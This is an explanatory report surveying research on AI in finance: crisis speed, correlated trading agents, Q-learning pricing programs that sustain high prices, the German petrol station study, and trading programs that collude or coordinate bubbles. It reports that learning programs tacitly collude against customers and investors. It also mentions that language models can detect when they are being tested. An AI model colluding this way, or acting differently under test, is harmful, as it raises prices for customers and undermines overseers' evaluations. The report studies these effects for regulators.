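Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue more broadly in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that AI speeds up crises. Fast systems that look after their owners' interests can make markets more efficient in normal times, but under severe stress the same speed can turn a sensible wish for safety into a fire sale or a run before the authorities can act. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect customers of the same few AI suppliers to hold similar beliefs and act in similar ways.

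They add that AI has few crises to learn from. A typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and the details differ each time. A system may therefore have earned its owner's trust through years of good performance on problems unlike those it faces in a crisis. This argument rests on economic reasoning, not measurement. Anand and colleagues report that Danielsson and Uthemann later modelled how speed and shared data make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt, which doesn't necessarily make crises more frequent.

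The fund experiment is also relevant to bank runs, because depositors have to guess what others will do. The language models in the experiment often split between leaving and staying, but a split may not save a bank. A bank that can quickly raise only enough cash to repay a fifth of its deposits fails if half the agents withdraw.

A short random delay, like the one for British car chargers, would spread withdrawals over several minutes without reducing the total. Regulators would need longer than that to arrange emergency loans, and they would need to see the withdrawals as they happened. An interviewee in Banking Dive challenged industry and open-source groups to build, within six months to a year, a first version of a system that could show regulators a crisis in real time. This could help regulators lend to a bank sooner, but it would not slow the run.

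### Would a mix of models help?

Firms could use different models as a precaution, but how well this works depends on why their orders are similar. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues distinguish similarity due to a shared model family from similarity due to shared surroundings, such as the same news. Mixing families reduces only the similarity due to family.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between two agents from the same family and 0.2 between agents from different families, and 100 agents are divided equally among the families. Their joint push is 0.71*s* with one family, 0.60*s* with two and 0.51*s* with five. It would still be 0.46*s* if every agent came from a different family. Most of the reduction comes from the first few families, and adding more cannot offset the effect of every agent reading the same false report.

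No firm has much reason to provide this diversity on its own. A bank that chose a weaker model to make the market safer would bear the whole cost, while every other firm shared the benefit. Regulators could require variety, but counting model suppliers would be a poor way to measure it, because how similarly firms trade can also depend on the data they buy and the goals they give their models.

Human traders could provide another kind of diversity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) proposes dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback remains. People might recognise a false story that deceives every AI agent, and they could keep trading if the agents had to stop. But people herded more than language models in Hansen and Lee's comparison, so a human market might not be calmer.

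### Stress tests and agents with public aims

Ross and colleagues want regulators to measure correlation across groups of models, as well as testing each model separately. A regulator could give firms' trading agents the same scenarios and compare their orders. The test would have to include each firm's own data, instructions and limits, and give more weight to firms that trade more. It would also have to let the agents' sales move the price, because a small difference in their first orders could grow once prices began to fall.

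Such a test could find shared weaknesses like the reversed colours if somebody thought to include them. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that serious crises are those the authorities didn't foresee, so passing a set of known scenarios would not prove a market is safe. Repeating the test with random changes to the news, prices and order of events would help but would not remove this problem.

Another proposal is to build public aims, such as Breeden's goal of market stability, into the agents. Barr called for "both rules- and values-based constraints" on AI in financial services. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that instructions can partly change how a model trades.

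Deciding what the instruction should be is harder. Danielsson and Uthemann note that even regulators describe their task in abstract terms such as "ensure financial stability". An agent selling £1 million of shares in a market worth trillions could reasonably conclude that its sale makes no difference, and a thousand similar agents could each conclude the same. If one agent held back while the others kept selling, its owner would lose money.

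False information could also lead an agent with a stability goal to destabilize prices. In Ross and colleagues' misinformation experiment, the share looked overpriced to an agent that believed the comments, so an agent instructed to keep prices close to their true value would have sold it too.

A precise limit, such as a cap on how fast an agent may sell when few buyers are left, does not require judging what is good for the market. A regulator could also use trading records to check whether an agent had obeyed the limit, whereas Brunnermeier argues that outsiders cannot verify an AI agent's goals. But if every firm used the same limit, their agents would slow down or stop at the same price, and the limit could have a magnet effect like a circuit breaker's.

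## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, and German petrol stations

In the earlier example of two car parks, each owner takes £360 a day while both charge £6, but either could take £405 by cutting the price to £4.50. Economists have long known how sellers can keep a price like £6 without any agreement. They disagree about whether pricing programs keep prices high in the same way, and whether programs have already done so at German petrol stations.

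### Why a high price can last

In the simplest account, each seller keeps its price high as long as its rival does and, after any price cut, charges the competitive price for ever. Economists call this a trigger strategy. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period at the high price, *D* its profit in the one period when it undercuts, and *N* its profit per period at the competitive price, after the rival retaliates. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the value to the seller today, in pounds, of £1 of next period's profit.

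Keeping the high price is then worth *C*/(1 − *d*) in total, and undercutting is worth *D* + *dN*/(1 − *d*). The first is at least as large as the second if:

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With *C* = 50, *D* = 100 and *N* = 10, *d* must be at least 50/90, or about 0.56, for the seller to keep the price. At *d* = 0.6, keeping the price is worth 125 and undercutting is worth 115. At *d* = 0.5, keeping it is worth 100 and undercutting 110, so the seller undercuts. For the car parks, the threshold is 45/85, or about 0.53.

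A slow response weakens the threat. If the rival takes *k* periods to react, the undercutter earns *D* in each of them, so *dᵏ* rather than *d* must reach the threshold. In the first example, a delay of ten periods raises the minimum *d* from 0.56 to 0.94. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that software that constantly watches rivals' prices removes most of this delay.

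Sellers who change prices every day meet the condition easily, because tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's. But the condition only explains why a high price would last once both sellers charge it, not how sellers who can't talk to each other reach that price. In early laboratory experiments, pairs of people often reached high prices without talking, groups of three rarely did, and groups of four or more almost never did.

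### How Q-learning works

Most research on whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high uses Q-learning, the simple kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that appeared in the fund experiment. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. The situation is usually the pair of prices the two sellers charged last time. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.

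In each period, the program finds the row for the current situation and charges the price with the highest estimate, except when it experiments by picking a price at random. It then observes its profit and the new situation, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + d × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one new observation moves the estimate. Suppose a car park's program has α = 0.15 and *d* = 0.95, and both sites charged £6 yesterday. Its table values a cut to £4.50 at £7,000 and staying at £6 at £6,950, so it cuts and takes £405. The best estimate in the new situation is £6,400, which is what £320 a day for ever is worth when *d* is 0.95. The update is:

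0.85 × £7,000 + 0.15 × (£405 + 0.95 × £6,400) = £6,923

The program now rates undercutting as worse than staying at £6, though nobody programmed it to treat price wars as expensive. The next time both sites have charged £6, it will keep that price unless it experiments.

Learning is slow because a program updates only one cell each period. It is also unreliable when two programs learn at once, because each is estimating the effect of its prices on a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. No general theorem guarantees that their learning will converge.

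### High prices in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put Q-learning programs in a simulated market with two sellers. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers could buy from either seller or from neither. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so each program's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs started with no knowledge of demand and could communicate only through prices.

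To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. For the car parks, a gain of 85% would mean takings of £354 a day.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed at which experimenting faded, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain was between 70% and 90%. They then varied the market around one representative combination:

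| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two sellers that care little about the future (*d* = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row supports the idea that the programs had learned something like a trigger strategy, because the threat of lower future profits can't restrain a seller that gives those future profits little weight. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a price cut, also made only modest gains.

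For a more direct test, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. Counting the price war, undercutting lost money in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the undercutter's total discounted profit by 3–4%. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop fits sellers punishing undercutting, because a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not produce it.

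The programs never used the textbook trigger strategy, in which a single price cut leads to permanent competition. They experimented at random so often that one of them would soon have set this off by cutting its price by accident.

### A threat, or an option nobody tried?

High prices can also come from poor learning. In 2023 Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that such outcomes only look collusive and come from too little exploration, as Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) recount in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*. A program may try £4.50 a few times while its rival is still charging random prices, record a poor result, and stop experimenting before it learns what £4.50 would earn once the rival stops pricing at random. This resembles the "hot stove" mistake in the fund experiment. Abada and others later found that more advanced programs earned more than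 Q-learning ones without colluding.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes changed the learning method so that programs also worked out what each price they had not charged would have earned. With that information, short-sighted programs priced competitively. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the explanation lies in how programs explore, and that programs that experiment at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

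Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, have since tested the reply much harder. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, stopped all learning, and first repeated the forced price cut. The rival cut its price in almost every pair, both prices nearly always recovered, and the cut lost money in 92% of pairs. The original result therefore replicated, but their further tests suggest that it doesn't prove the programs had learned a threat.

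The researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should not trigger a price cut from a colluding rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, just as it had when it was undercut. The researchers also matched the programs with a scripted rival that used the textbook trigger strategy and began at a high price. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it, and the high price never returned in those pairings.

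The recovery after a price cut was weak evidence too. In 89% of pairs, play led back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so it would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs with tables of random numbers returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though they took nearly three times as long.

A program may cut its price in an unfamiliar situation just because it has learned little about that situation. In Calvano and colleagues' design, the table starts with estimates that assume the rival sets prices at random, and the best reply to such a rival is closer to the competitive price than to the high one. Cells the program rarely visits may stay close to those estimates, and the resulting price cut would look like retaliation.

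Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a cleverer seller could profit by breaking the arrangement. Calvano and colleagues calculated that, at the prices the programs had settled on, the average program gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit, and concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best complete plan against each program's fixed table, allowing any number of price changes, and found that it would earn 17.5% more on average. They think the earlier calculation allowed only one price change at a time. Part of the gap comes from training, because the figure fell to 10.4% when they followed the original stopping rule more closely, but they tested only five pairs this way.

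Customers pay the high price whether or not punishment sustains it, but the difference matters to an authority looking for evidence, since a test for punishment would miss high prices that don't rely on it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can, with a probability above zero, keep prices high forever without punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the common view that programs which reach high prices this way must be badly designed and that firms would therefore soon replace them.

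The answer also affects the remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each program with one from another training run, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. For the car parks, that would be a drop from £5.34 to £4.27. A new competitor or a retrained program might therefore bring prices down, at least for a while. Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched their programs, but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

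### Faster learners and less tidy markets

Training time is the most obvious obstacle outside a simulation. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle at a typical setting, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. The researchers answered that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs in simulations before using them. But a simulated rival may behave differently from the real one, and the re-matching results show that coordination transfers badly to a new partner.

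*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern method, soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks, so the profit from charging £5 also changes the estimates for £4.90 and £5.10. The method also experiments more where its estimates are uncertain. Pairs of these programs could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes. In 36% of simulations, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this test too easy to pass, so Frick's result is better evidence of how quickly the programs reach collusive prices than of whether the threat of punishment keeps prices there.

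Pricing programs based on neural networks may still learn something closer to a real threat. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), such programs reached high prices and behaved in ways that fit the theory of reward and punishment. The proposed countermeasure targets the punishment that keeps those prices up, so it would presumably do little where prices are high only because no program has tried a lower one.

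In most simulations, sellers change prices at the same moment, which real sellers rarely do. Conjeaud and colleagues had two Q-learning programs update at random times and varied how often their updates coincided. Programs with no memory stopped colluding when their updates were mostly separate. Programs that knew only the rival's average price since their own last update colluded only when most updates coincided. But programs that could see the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing. Random timing may therefore do little to prevent collusion where anyone can look up prices online.

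Rival firms may also use different kinds of program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. In its own simulations, one type of learner raised prices when it met a copy of itself, but mixtures of types rarely priced above the competitive level. (Later experiments replace these learners with language models, which don't start from an empty table.)

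Finally, pricing software can keep prices high only if firms want to use it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), a laboratory experiment, many people handed their pricing to a program at first, but fewer did so as they gained experience. People who had fully delegated had higher prices than the other groups in the first round of the game, but their prices declined in later rounds.

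### Finding pricing software in German petrol prices

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public body, which passes the prices on to websites and apps for drivers. The rule gave researchers a record of prices at every station in the country. It also gives pricing software complete data on rivals' prices.

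According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad and colleagues inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set prices. They tracked how many times a day the station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

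About 20% of stations passed this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software. This timing suggests the test is detecting the software, but it can still miss a station whose software changed its prices gradually, or wrongly count one that hired a more active manager.

Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station with an ambitious manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. Brand headquarters can subsidise the software or train staff, and their decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. But the method would give the wrong answer if brands changed something else about their pricing at the same time.

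### Margins rose only where every station adopted

In their summary of the version accepted for publication, Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. The published study found higher margins only at stations with competitors. Better forecasting could raise margins without any loss of competition, but it seems unlikely to explain this pattern because it should also benefit stations with no local rival.

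In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing programs. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% compared with areas where none did, while Frick describes it as almost a third. A December 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues gave 38% for two-station areas, or 3.2 cents a litre, which is €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. The 28% for two-station areas in Hammond and colleagues' report comes from an early draft. The estimates changed as the researchers revised how they identified adopters, but every version found no increase if only one of two stations adopted.

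The draft also reports that margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had the software. If the software were simply bad at competing, margins should have risen immediately. The delay suggests that the software or the people using it were learning.

After both stations adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a rise. Faster reactions to rivals were one of the signs used to identify adoption, so the method partly explains the increase in speed, but it does not explain the difference between cuts and rises. This pattern is closer to a real punishment strategy than the behaviour of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs, which responded to cuts and rises in the same way.

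### What the study can't show

Assad and colleagues never saw the software, so they can't say whether it learned to avoid price wars or followed a rule that someone had written. A fixed rule can be enough to keep prices high. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) found that some online retailers had technology that responded automatically to rivals' prices, and showed in a model that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms compete.

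The car parks illustrate one way this could happen. Suppose one site's program always matches the other's price immediately. The other owner then cannot win customers by undercutting, and at any shared price *p* each site fills 120 − 10*p* spaces. Each site therefore earns the most revenue at £6, the monopoly price, even though neither side has learned to make threats or given up an opportunity.

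Automatic matching alone doesn't fit the German results well, because it could have raised prices with only one adopter, as it does in the car parks, and would not need a year to work. But the delay might have arisen because station owners took months to notice that a rival matched every cut, or because managers changed the software's settings as they gained experience.

A year of hourly price changes is about 8,800 periods, far fewer than even Frick's programs needed. Commercial software may learn faster because it starts with years of past prices and sales. People can also learn on this timescale. Frick notes that the increase in Germany took about as long as collusion took to develop among human petrol retailers in an earlier study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos. The delay is therefore good evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether the software or the people learned.

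The researchers also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software supplier. If they did, the software might have passed information between them or applied one pricing policy to both, which is a different problem from two separate programs learning to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software company or petrol brand in the study. They want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software, which would show whether neighbouring stations share a supplier. They also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, for example to see whether a program responds to price cuts with a trigger strategy.

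### Evidence from other markets

Later field evidence suggests that pricing software does not always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2024) found that the link between algorithm use and prices depends on how hard it is for customers to search. Online sellers also bid against each other for advertising. If their programs learn to keep those bids low, the sellers' costs fall and customers may pay less.

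Australian petrol retailers' margins rose by roughly 30% as longer, less predictable price cycles replaced a regular weekly one, Byrne says in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. In the new cycles, a small group of stations raised prices first and the rest followed over several days. The increase is about as large as the German one, so a jump in margins isn't enough to show that learning software caused it.

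A market's rules may matter as much as the pricing software. Western Australia and Germany both publish petrol prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has also required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies link the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany lets stations change prices whenever they like, and a 2026 study by Felix Montag and others found that publishing prices there had strengthened competition. Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations suggest that publishing prices and making all sellers change them at the same time is the riskiest combination when learning programs set the prices.

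## Trading programs that learn to trade less aggressively

Two pricing programs can keep prices high by not undercutting each other. Similarly, in a securities market, two funds with the same private information can raise their profits by trading on it less heavily than they would if they competed. The investors on the other side of their trades then lose more, and the market price reflects less of what the funds know.

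### Why a cartel of traders would hold back

Suppose two hedge funds have each worked out from their own research that a share priced at £100 will be worth £112 tomorrow. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1, partly because sellers take heavy buying as a sign of good news. Both funds pay the price that results from their combined orders.

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
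| The funds compete | 4,000 each | £108 | £16,000 each |
| The funds act as a cartel | 3,000 each | £106 | £18,000 each |
| One fund breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

Two funds acting as a cartel buy less than competing funds would, because they take into account the cost that each fund's buying imposes on the other, which competing funds ignore. The price therefore rises by only half of the £12 gap instead of two-thirds.

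These profits are exactly 50 times the car parks' takings, so the incentives are the same, and the threat of future competition can hold the cartel together if *d* is at least 0.53. But a car park owner can read the neighbour's sign, whereas a fund can't see its rival's orders, only the price, which other people's orders also move. If the price reaches £107.50 instead of £106, the rival may have bought 1,500 extra shares, or someone else may have. The rival is almost certainly responsible if outsiders' orders usually come to about 100 shares, but the fund can barely tell from the price if they usually come to 10,000.

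### A simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could collude under these conditions. In each period their simulated market trades a new asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value becomes known when the period ends. It has four kinds of participant:

- Two speculators know the asset's value in advance.
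- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- Uninformed investors ignore the news and buy more the further the price falls below its long-run average.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

Q-learning programs acted as the speculators. They used a table of 46,500 cells to choose among 15 order sizes based on the last price, the last value and the current value. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and waited until the programs' behaviour had stayed the same for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

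When there was little noise in the market, the programs scored about 75% on Calvano and colleagues' scale, where a perfect cartel scores 100%. Their profits rose by only about 10%, because even a perfect cartel of two earns little more than two competitors (12.5% more in the example above).

### With little noise, a price threshold

The programs learned something close to a trigger strategy when noise was low and there were many uninformed investors. They placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the news. After a larger move, both traded aggressively for a period or two, which lowered both programs' profits, and then returned to small orders.

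The programs reached this pattern by trial and error, without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when both ordered at random, large orders earned the most, so the programs' profit estimates for them were high. As the random experiments faded, both programs placed large orders all the time, and profits fell, followed by the estimates. Eventually, the estimates for small orders rose above those for large ones after moderate price moves. Once both programs placed small orders, prices kept moving moderately, so the same situation recurred. After a big price move, large orders were still the better choice.

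Dou and colleagues tested for a threshold by disturbing the price with an artificial outside order. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on average, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. But the threshold is partly built in, because the programs record prices on a scale of 31 steps. The smallest disturbance moved the price by at most about a tenth of a step, so most of the time it would not have changed the recorded price.

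In a more convincing test, the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, and profits fell to the competitive level. Collusion therefore depended on reacting to past prices, though not necessarily on a threat. The main tests only pushed prices in the direction that an overeager rival would. Pushing them the other way would be a useful check, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing programs reacted to a rival's price rise just as they did to a cut.

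### With a lot of noise, a bias against large orders

As noise increases, the last price becomes a less reliable sign of what the rival did, and profits fall towards the competitive level. Profits rise again at still higher noise because of the same "hot stove" mistake that made programs leave the fund too often.

Suppose the rival fund buys 3,000 shares, and outsiders are equally likely to buy or sell 10,000. The best order is still 4,500 shares, but its results vary more:

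| Order | Outsiders buy | Outsiders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 shares | –£24,750 | £65,250 | £20,250 |
| 3,000 shares | –£12,000 | £48,000 | £18,000 |

A program that has bad luck with the larger order rarely tries it again, so its low estimate of that order's profit lasts. If it has good luck, it keeps using the larger order and corrects its overestimate. When both programs become biased against large orders this way, they earn more than they would in competition.

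Dou and colleagues call the low-noise mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one "artificial stupidity". To tell them apart, they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. In the noisy market, that program gained at its rival's expense and the rival didn't react. How much the programs valued future profits also made almost no difference in the noisy market, whereas in the quiet market, programs that valued future profits more colluded more.

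At intermediate noise levels, prices are too noisy for a program to tell what a rival did, and losses are too small to teach programs to avoid large orders. Dou and colleagues report some excess profit even in this range. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, however, describes collusion as occurring at low and high noise "but not in the middle".

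If there are few uninformed investors, the price threshold fails even in a quiet market. The market maker then sets prices mainly by what the orders reveal about the asset's value. Speculators have to trade cautiously to protect their information, so their orders affect the price too little for a rival to monitor them. The bias against large orders still produces excess profits in such markets.

### Who pays

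Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and leave prices further from true values. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024), points out a paradox in the first mechanism. Programs can monitor each other only if prices are informative, but the collusion that this monitoring allows makes prices less informative.

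In the quiet market, each program earned about 54 per period and the uninformed investors lost about 108. Collusion raised profits by about 10%, so it accounts for roughly 10 of the 108. The investors would have lost the rest to competing speculators anyway. In the noisy market, the uninformed investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Adding speculators weakened collusion, although in the quiet market it did so only from the fourth speculator on.

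### Programs that plan ahead

These programs could only react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which programs could also plan for how a trade now would change the market later. The market included momentum traders, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing.

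The planning programs learned to trade too much rather than hold back. After good news, they bought together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. Momentum traders then bought too, and the programs sold to them. Suppose news raises a share's value from £100 to £105. The programs buy at an average of £104, momentum traders push the price to £112, and the programs sell at an average of £109. The programs make £5 a share, while the momentum traders hold shares that fall back to £105.

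Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on small orders. Once the price is far above the true value, each program can gain by selling before the others do. And if one program doesn't join in at the start, no bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. When momentum trading was strong, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by combining several price thresholds.

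The second study matters more for systemic risk. Programs that hold back make prices slow to adjust and cost other investors a little on each trade, but coordinated buying and selling makes prices more volatile and can end in what Goldstein (2026) calls a "crash-like reversal". The evidence is less mature, though, and Goldstein describes both papers as work in progress.

### Market makers that stop cutting prices too soon

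Market makers, who profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices, can also learn to charge too much. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had Q-learning programs compete to sell an asset to customers, some of whom had more information about its value than the programs did.

A market maker loses money to better-informed customers, a problem called adverse selection, and has to charge everyone more to cover the losses. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth £95 or £105. A fifth of customers know its value and buy only if it is worth £105, and the rest buy or sell at random. Then 60% of purchases happen when the asset is worth £105, so the competitive selling price, at which the market maker breaks even, is £101.

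The programs learned to charge more when adverse selection was worse, but they stopped undercutting each other too soon. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the researchers' summary of the published paper, reports that prices were sometimes almost twice the competitive level, even after about a million simulated trades. Getting close to the competitive level could take billions of trades.

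As in Dou and colleagues' noisy market, the cause is unclear feedback. Suppose undercutting raises a program's average profit by 10p a trade, but luck typically moves the profit on each trade by £5. The program would need about 20,000 trades at each price to tell with any confidence which one earns more. These market makers had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't have been punishing each other.

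Contrary to standard theory, prices exceeded the competitive level by more when there was less adverse selection, because the programs' feedback was noisier. The programs also raised prices quickly when conditions worsened and cut them slowly when conditions improved. Prices were closer to the competitive level when there were more programs.

### From the laboratory to real markets

In his forum paper, Goldstein argues that such experiments are "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. He says that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but programs "do not know the difference between the two". The slides for the talk contain a milder claim, that experiments with AI are "less subject" to this concern.

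A Q-learning program cannot act differently because it is in an experiment, since its table of order sizes does not record whether it is in one. (Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.) That removes one reason why Q-learning results might not carry over from experiments to real markets, but the market, the rivals and the algorithm also have to be similar, and other experiments suggest that each of them matters.

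Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, based their market on data for ten US shares and used neural networks instead of tables. They also ruled out collusion by giving the programs no information that past trades could have affected. The programs traded more aggressively than an ideal trader as their number grew, the opposite of Dou and colleagues' result. Each program's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from.

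Learning rules much simpler than Q-learning can also lead to collusion. Ferrara (2025) found that a market maker and a trader settled on inflated prices using a rule that repeatedly adjusts a strategy in whatever direction increases wealth. But Anand and colleagues found that Q-learning programs and language models behaved differently in the same fund, so we can't assume that a result for one kind of AI holds for another.

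The high-noise mechanism depends especially on how well the rival programs learn. The 2024 version of Dou and colleagues' paper says it works if the programs are "equally naive". A fund with better software could trade more aggressively, as in the first example, and would earn £20,250 on average instead of £18,000. Its rival wouldn't retaliate, so nothing would discourage the fund from doing this every day. This collusion should therefore be fragile wherever one firm learns better than the rest.

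Dou and colleagues call their study a qualitative proof of concept. Checking it against real trading is difficult because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Regulators know somewhat more. In the EU, firms' trade reports include a code for the algorithm responsible, but the code doesn't show how the algorithm learns or whether a rival uses the same one.

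### Surveillance based on results

Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent, because trading programs can coordinate without either. Dou and Goldstein say regulators have shown interest in the research (Fortune, 2025).

Suspicions of collusion have started from market data before. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz found that market makers on the US exchange Nasdaq, where prices moved in eighths of a dollar, avoided quoting odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. According to Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, people took the pattern as evidence of tacit collusion. The US Department of Justice then found support in recordings of traders' telephone calls, but programs that learn separately would leave no such recordings.

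The uneven price changes that Colliard and colleagues found could serve as a similar warning sign. Programs that learn to place only small orders are harder to detect. After an option expires, a regulator could check how much of its final value the earlier price reflected, but a low figure might only mean that few traders had good information. Replaying a price shock to a firm's program could reveal a price threshold, but it would not detect a program that has stopped placing large orders altogether.

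Even a clear finding might not lead to a penalty. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. The objection matters more for enforcement than for the economics, because no law obliges a fund to trade on everything it knows.

Coordinated bubbles are a more promising target. The programs' buying and selling would show up in trading records, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation already defines manipulation partly by its effects, such as an artificial price. US regulators have warned of AI collusion, but the rules the SEC proposed in 2023 on firms' use of AI and similar technology dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their clients. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

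### Limits on memory and smaller price steps

Market rules could make collusion harder without anyone having to prove that it happened. For example, a rule could limit what trading programs remember. Such a limit ended collusion in Dou and colleagues' quiet market, but they warn that it could worsen the bias against large orders, so a rule that helped in one market might do harm in another.

Regulators can also change the tick size, the smallest step by which prices can move. Suppose two market makers sell a share worth $100.00. Both quote $100.10 and split the customers evenly, so each earns an average of 5 cents per customer in the market. With a 5-cent tick, a market maker that undercuts to $100.05 wins every customer but still earns only 5 cents on each, so it gains nothing. With a 1-cent tick, it can quote $100.09 and earn 9 cents on each. Both then have reason to keep undercutting until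 the price reaches $100.02.

Cartea and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more detailed model. A large tick obstructs competition, and a smaller one limits how much market makers can overcharge, though their programs take longer to settle. This limit applies when the programs reach prices where neither can gain by changing its own price alone. The Q-learning programs in the study often didn't reach such prices, and they charged more than the limit.

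Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller tick can even widen the gap between buying and selling prices. In the earlier example, a program needed about 20,000 trades at each price to detect a gain of 10p. If halving the tick halves the gain from each undercut, the program needs four times as many trades at each of twice as many prices, so learning takes about eight times as long.

US regulators have begun cutting the tick for some shares from one cent to half a cent to increase competition. The experiments suggest that the effect will depend partly on how market makers' software learns. Regulators would therefore do well to find out in which shares learning programs are common, then compare trading costs in those shares before and after the change.

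## Language models as rival price setters

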